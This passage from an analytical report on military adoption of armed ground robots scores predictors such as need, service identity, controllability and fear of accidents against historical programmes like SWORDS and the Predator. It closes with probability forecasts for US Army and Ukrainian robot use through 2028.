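The need signal correctly predicted adoption in Ukraine, but it did worse elsewhere than its supporters would expect. It wrongly predicted adoption of Gladiator, SWORDS and MAARS, all in years when Americans were dying in Iraq or Afghanistan. The SWORDS error came in 2007, the deadliest year of the Iraq war for American troops, and the robot was cheap. Need depends on how many deaths a particular robot would prevent, which published casualty figures do not show. The signal also cannot predict wars, so in mid-2000 it gave no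 reason to expect the armed Predator, which it strongly favored fifteen months later.

Fear of accidents is the worst predictor, with four out of ten forecasts right in the table. That score assumes forecasters knew about the uncommanded movements of SWORDS and Gladiator, which officials discussed publicly only later. An outsider relying on published accidents would have got two right.

Two crude rules provide a baseline for these scores. Predicting rejection every time would have scored six. Predicting rejection for every armed robot that has to drive, and adoption for everything else, would have scored nine, with Ukraine as the only error. None of the four signals scored higher than nine. But the driving rule doesn't explain why militaries reject these robots, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when they will start accepting them.

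### How far to trust the scores

With only ten cases, controllability's lead could be luck. A forecaster tossing a coin would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, and at least one of four such forecasters would do so about 20% of the time.

The rules and dates were also chosen with hindsight. If regular money alone had satisfied the identity rule, the forecasts for the MULE, the Uran-9 and the Robotic Combat Vehicle would have changed to "adopt", and identity's score would have dropped from seven to four. The Predator's mark for controllability depends on giving more weight to its working link than to its frequent crashes. Someone who disagreed with that weighting would lower controllability's score to seven.

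The signals are not independent either. Identity and controllability make the same prediction in seven of the ten rows. An army that distrusts a robot won't give it a budget line or train people to run it, and a robot without funding or trained operators will perform badly in trials. The Army's refusal to pay for more SWORDS robots counts here as evidence for identity, but it could as easily have resulted from distrust.

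Eight of the cases are American, and the other two come from opposing sides in one war. SWORDS and MAARS are nearly one case, since the same company built both for the same army. Israel, Turkey, South Korea and China build armed machines too, but they publish much less about the ones they cancel. A table built from their records might rank the explanations differently.

### What the signals leave out

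The scores measure whether a military adopts a weapon and are of little use in forecasting how many it buys or how soon, the points on which Replicator went wrong. Research on the spread of military technology deals with those questions more directly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology through a country's forces matters more to military power than inventing it. Steckler builds on Ding and on Horowitz's work on the difficulty of organisational change.

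The Carnegie study sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the American military into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Culture corresponds to service identity, and technical problems, testing and oversight relate to controllability or accidents. None of the signals covers the other four. Replicator had a clear purpose and the Deputy Secretary of Defense's backing, but its money passed through the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Two separate offices then managed the Switchblade purchase.

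On culture, the study finds that the Army resists new methods but, once committed, refuses to drop them. In 2016 Michael Lundy, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre, gave an unusually plain statement of the identity explanation when he rejected buying more drones, saying "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

Steckler also reports, citing a defence official, that a warship captain put off installing AI-based software during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The captain delayed despite facing an urgent threat that the software might have helped counter. This supports the controllability explanation over the need explanation, though it rests on one official's account.

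He expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove political obstacles quickly and to wear down cultural ones after some early defeats. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for crewless systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Factories would adapt more slowly. One manufacturer told him that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much, because American rules exclude Chinese parts from weapons. Even heavy losses do not guarantee quick change. American troops in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles but waited years for them while roadside bombs killed hundreds.

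The study draws on interviews and Steckler's own service. It does not compare weapons that spread with weapons that stalled, so it can show that all eight obstacles exist but not which one determines whether a weapon spreads. The Shadow drone in its case study was also ageing and could not keep up with the helicopters, and units with the same culture might have accepted a better one.

### The signals at the end of 2026

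The evidence on American funding for ground robots is mixed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the Defense Secretary wants $50 billion from Congress for autonomous and robotic systems. But Nexithon Technologies, citing another firm's tabulation, reports that the Pentagon's main list of weapons programmes for fiscal year 2027 includes no ground robot. It also puts ground vehicles at $210 million of the $13.4 billion declared for autonomy in 2026, or 1.6%. Nexithon's investment blog is weak evidence, but others can easily check whether the list omits ground robots.

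Army robotics careers are at an early stage. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week pilot course in February 2026 for leaders of units with ground and air robots. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) covers new units for testing these systems. According to Steckler, the Army's new robotics technicians will serve at brigade level or above, so platoons will not have their own.

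The trials are more ambitious than the budget. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Bragg in August using crewless systems to help breach obstacles. *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports tests in which Bradleys carry small ground robots that could scout or attack.

The robots closest to a purchase are unarmed. John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, lists their tasks as resupply, evacuating the wounded and extending radio networks. Six companies will each deliver four prototypes, which a unit will assess in early 2027. The U.S. Army plans to assess breaching robots at about the same time, to help it decide on production. Price may be a problem again. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider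 use of ground robots*, notes that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The chances below are rough judgements that assume the United States does not enter a large ground war.

| Forecast | Chance | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The US Army signs a production contract for at least 200 supply or evacuation robots by the end of 2028 | 60% | Another round of prototypes after the 2027 assessment |
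| The US Army declares a first platoon that combines soldiers and robots by 30 September 2027 | 60% | No announcement, or a unit that only borrows robots for an exercise |
| No US Army brigade has armed ground robots as standard equipment, cleared to fire beside its own infantry, by the end of 2028 | 90% | A purchase line in the budget, then delivery to a brigade with live-fire approval |
| Combat stays below 10% of Ukraine's ground-robot missions in 2027, if the war continues | 80% | Defence ministry figures above that share |
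| No government or UN body confirms, by the end of 2028, that software killed a person whom no human had selected, mines aside | 90% | An official admission, or an inquiry with the weapon's records |

The supply contract has a precedent in the Army's 2019 order of 624 small robots to carry equipment for infantry, which cost $162.4 million, or about $260,000 each. The Army itself forecasts the platoon, and Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gives the date as fiscal year 2027. An army can meet such a date by declaring a unit ready, so the platoon should count only if the robots are permanently assigned to it.

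The Army and Marine Corps have tried at least five armed robots meant to fight close to their own troops since 2003 and adopted none. A standard rule for estimating from short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next programme a 1 in 7 chance of adoption, or about 14%. Two years is a short time to complete a purchase, so 10% seems reasonable for armed robots in brigades within that period.

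A ground war in which drones killed many American soldiers would raise that chance to perhaps 35%, but not much higher by 2028, given how long the mine-resistant vehicles took. If the Army instead bought hundreds of armed robots in peacetime, without such losses, the need explanation would look much weaker, and the new headquarters for autonomous warfare would explain much of the change. If drones killed American troops for a year while reliable, affordable robots were available, and commanders still kept the robots in the rear, identity or fear of accidents would look like a much stronger explanation than it does in the table.

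The forecasts also depend on what the robots are meant to shoot at. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) describes a contract of nearly $20 million for vehicles to support air defence. If either service has armed ground robots in routine use near its troops by the end of 2028, there is perhaps a three in four chance that the robots' main targets will be drones. A robot bought mainly to shoot at infantry would count against the view that militaries accept autonomous weapons against machines before they accept them against people.

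An accident would provide another test. Steckler reports that the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in a May 2025 memorandum, which makes an accident with a new robot more likely. If a robot killed an American soldier during a trial, the older record suggests that the programme would survive if it already had a production contract and trained units, but would probably end if the robot were still a prototype. If the Army instead resumed live firing with a prototype within a year, fear of accidents would matter less on the ground than the SWORDS story implies.

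The forecast about human targets covers only confirmed cases, because nobody can score an event that stays secret. The event itself is much more likely than its confirmation. The radio link is the condition to watch, since months without a reliable one would push either side in Ukraine to let software finish more of the attack, probably against vehicles first. In the United States, Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands Army special operations forces, told senators in May 2026 that AI "is not a replacement for human decision-making". The rewritten Directive 3000.09, once the Pentagon publishes it, will show whether that remains policy. An exemption from senior review for weapons that select people would be the clearest early sign that the 90% is too high.
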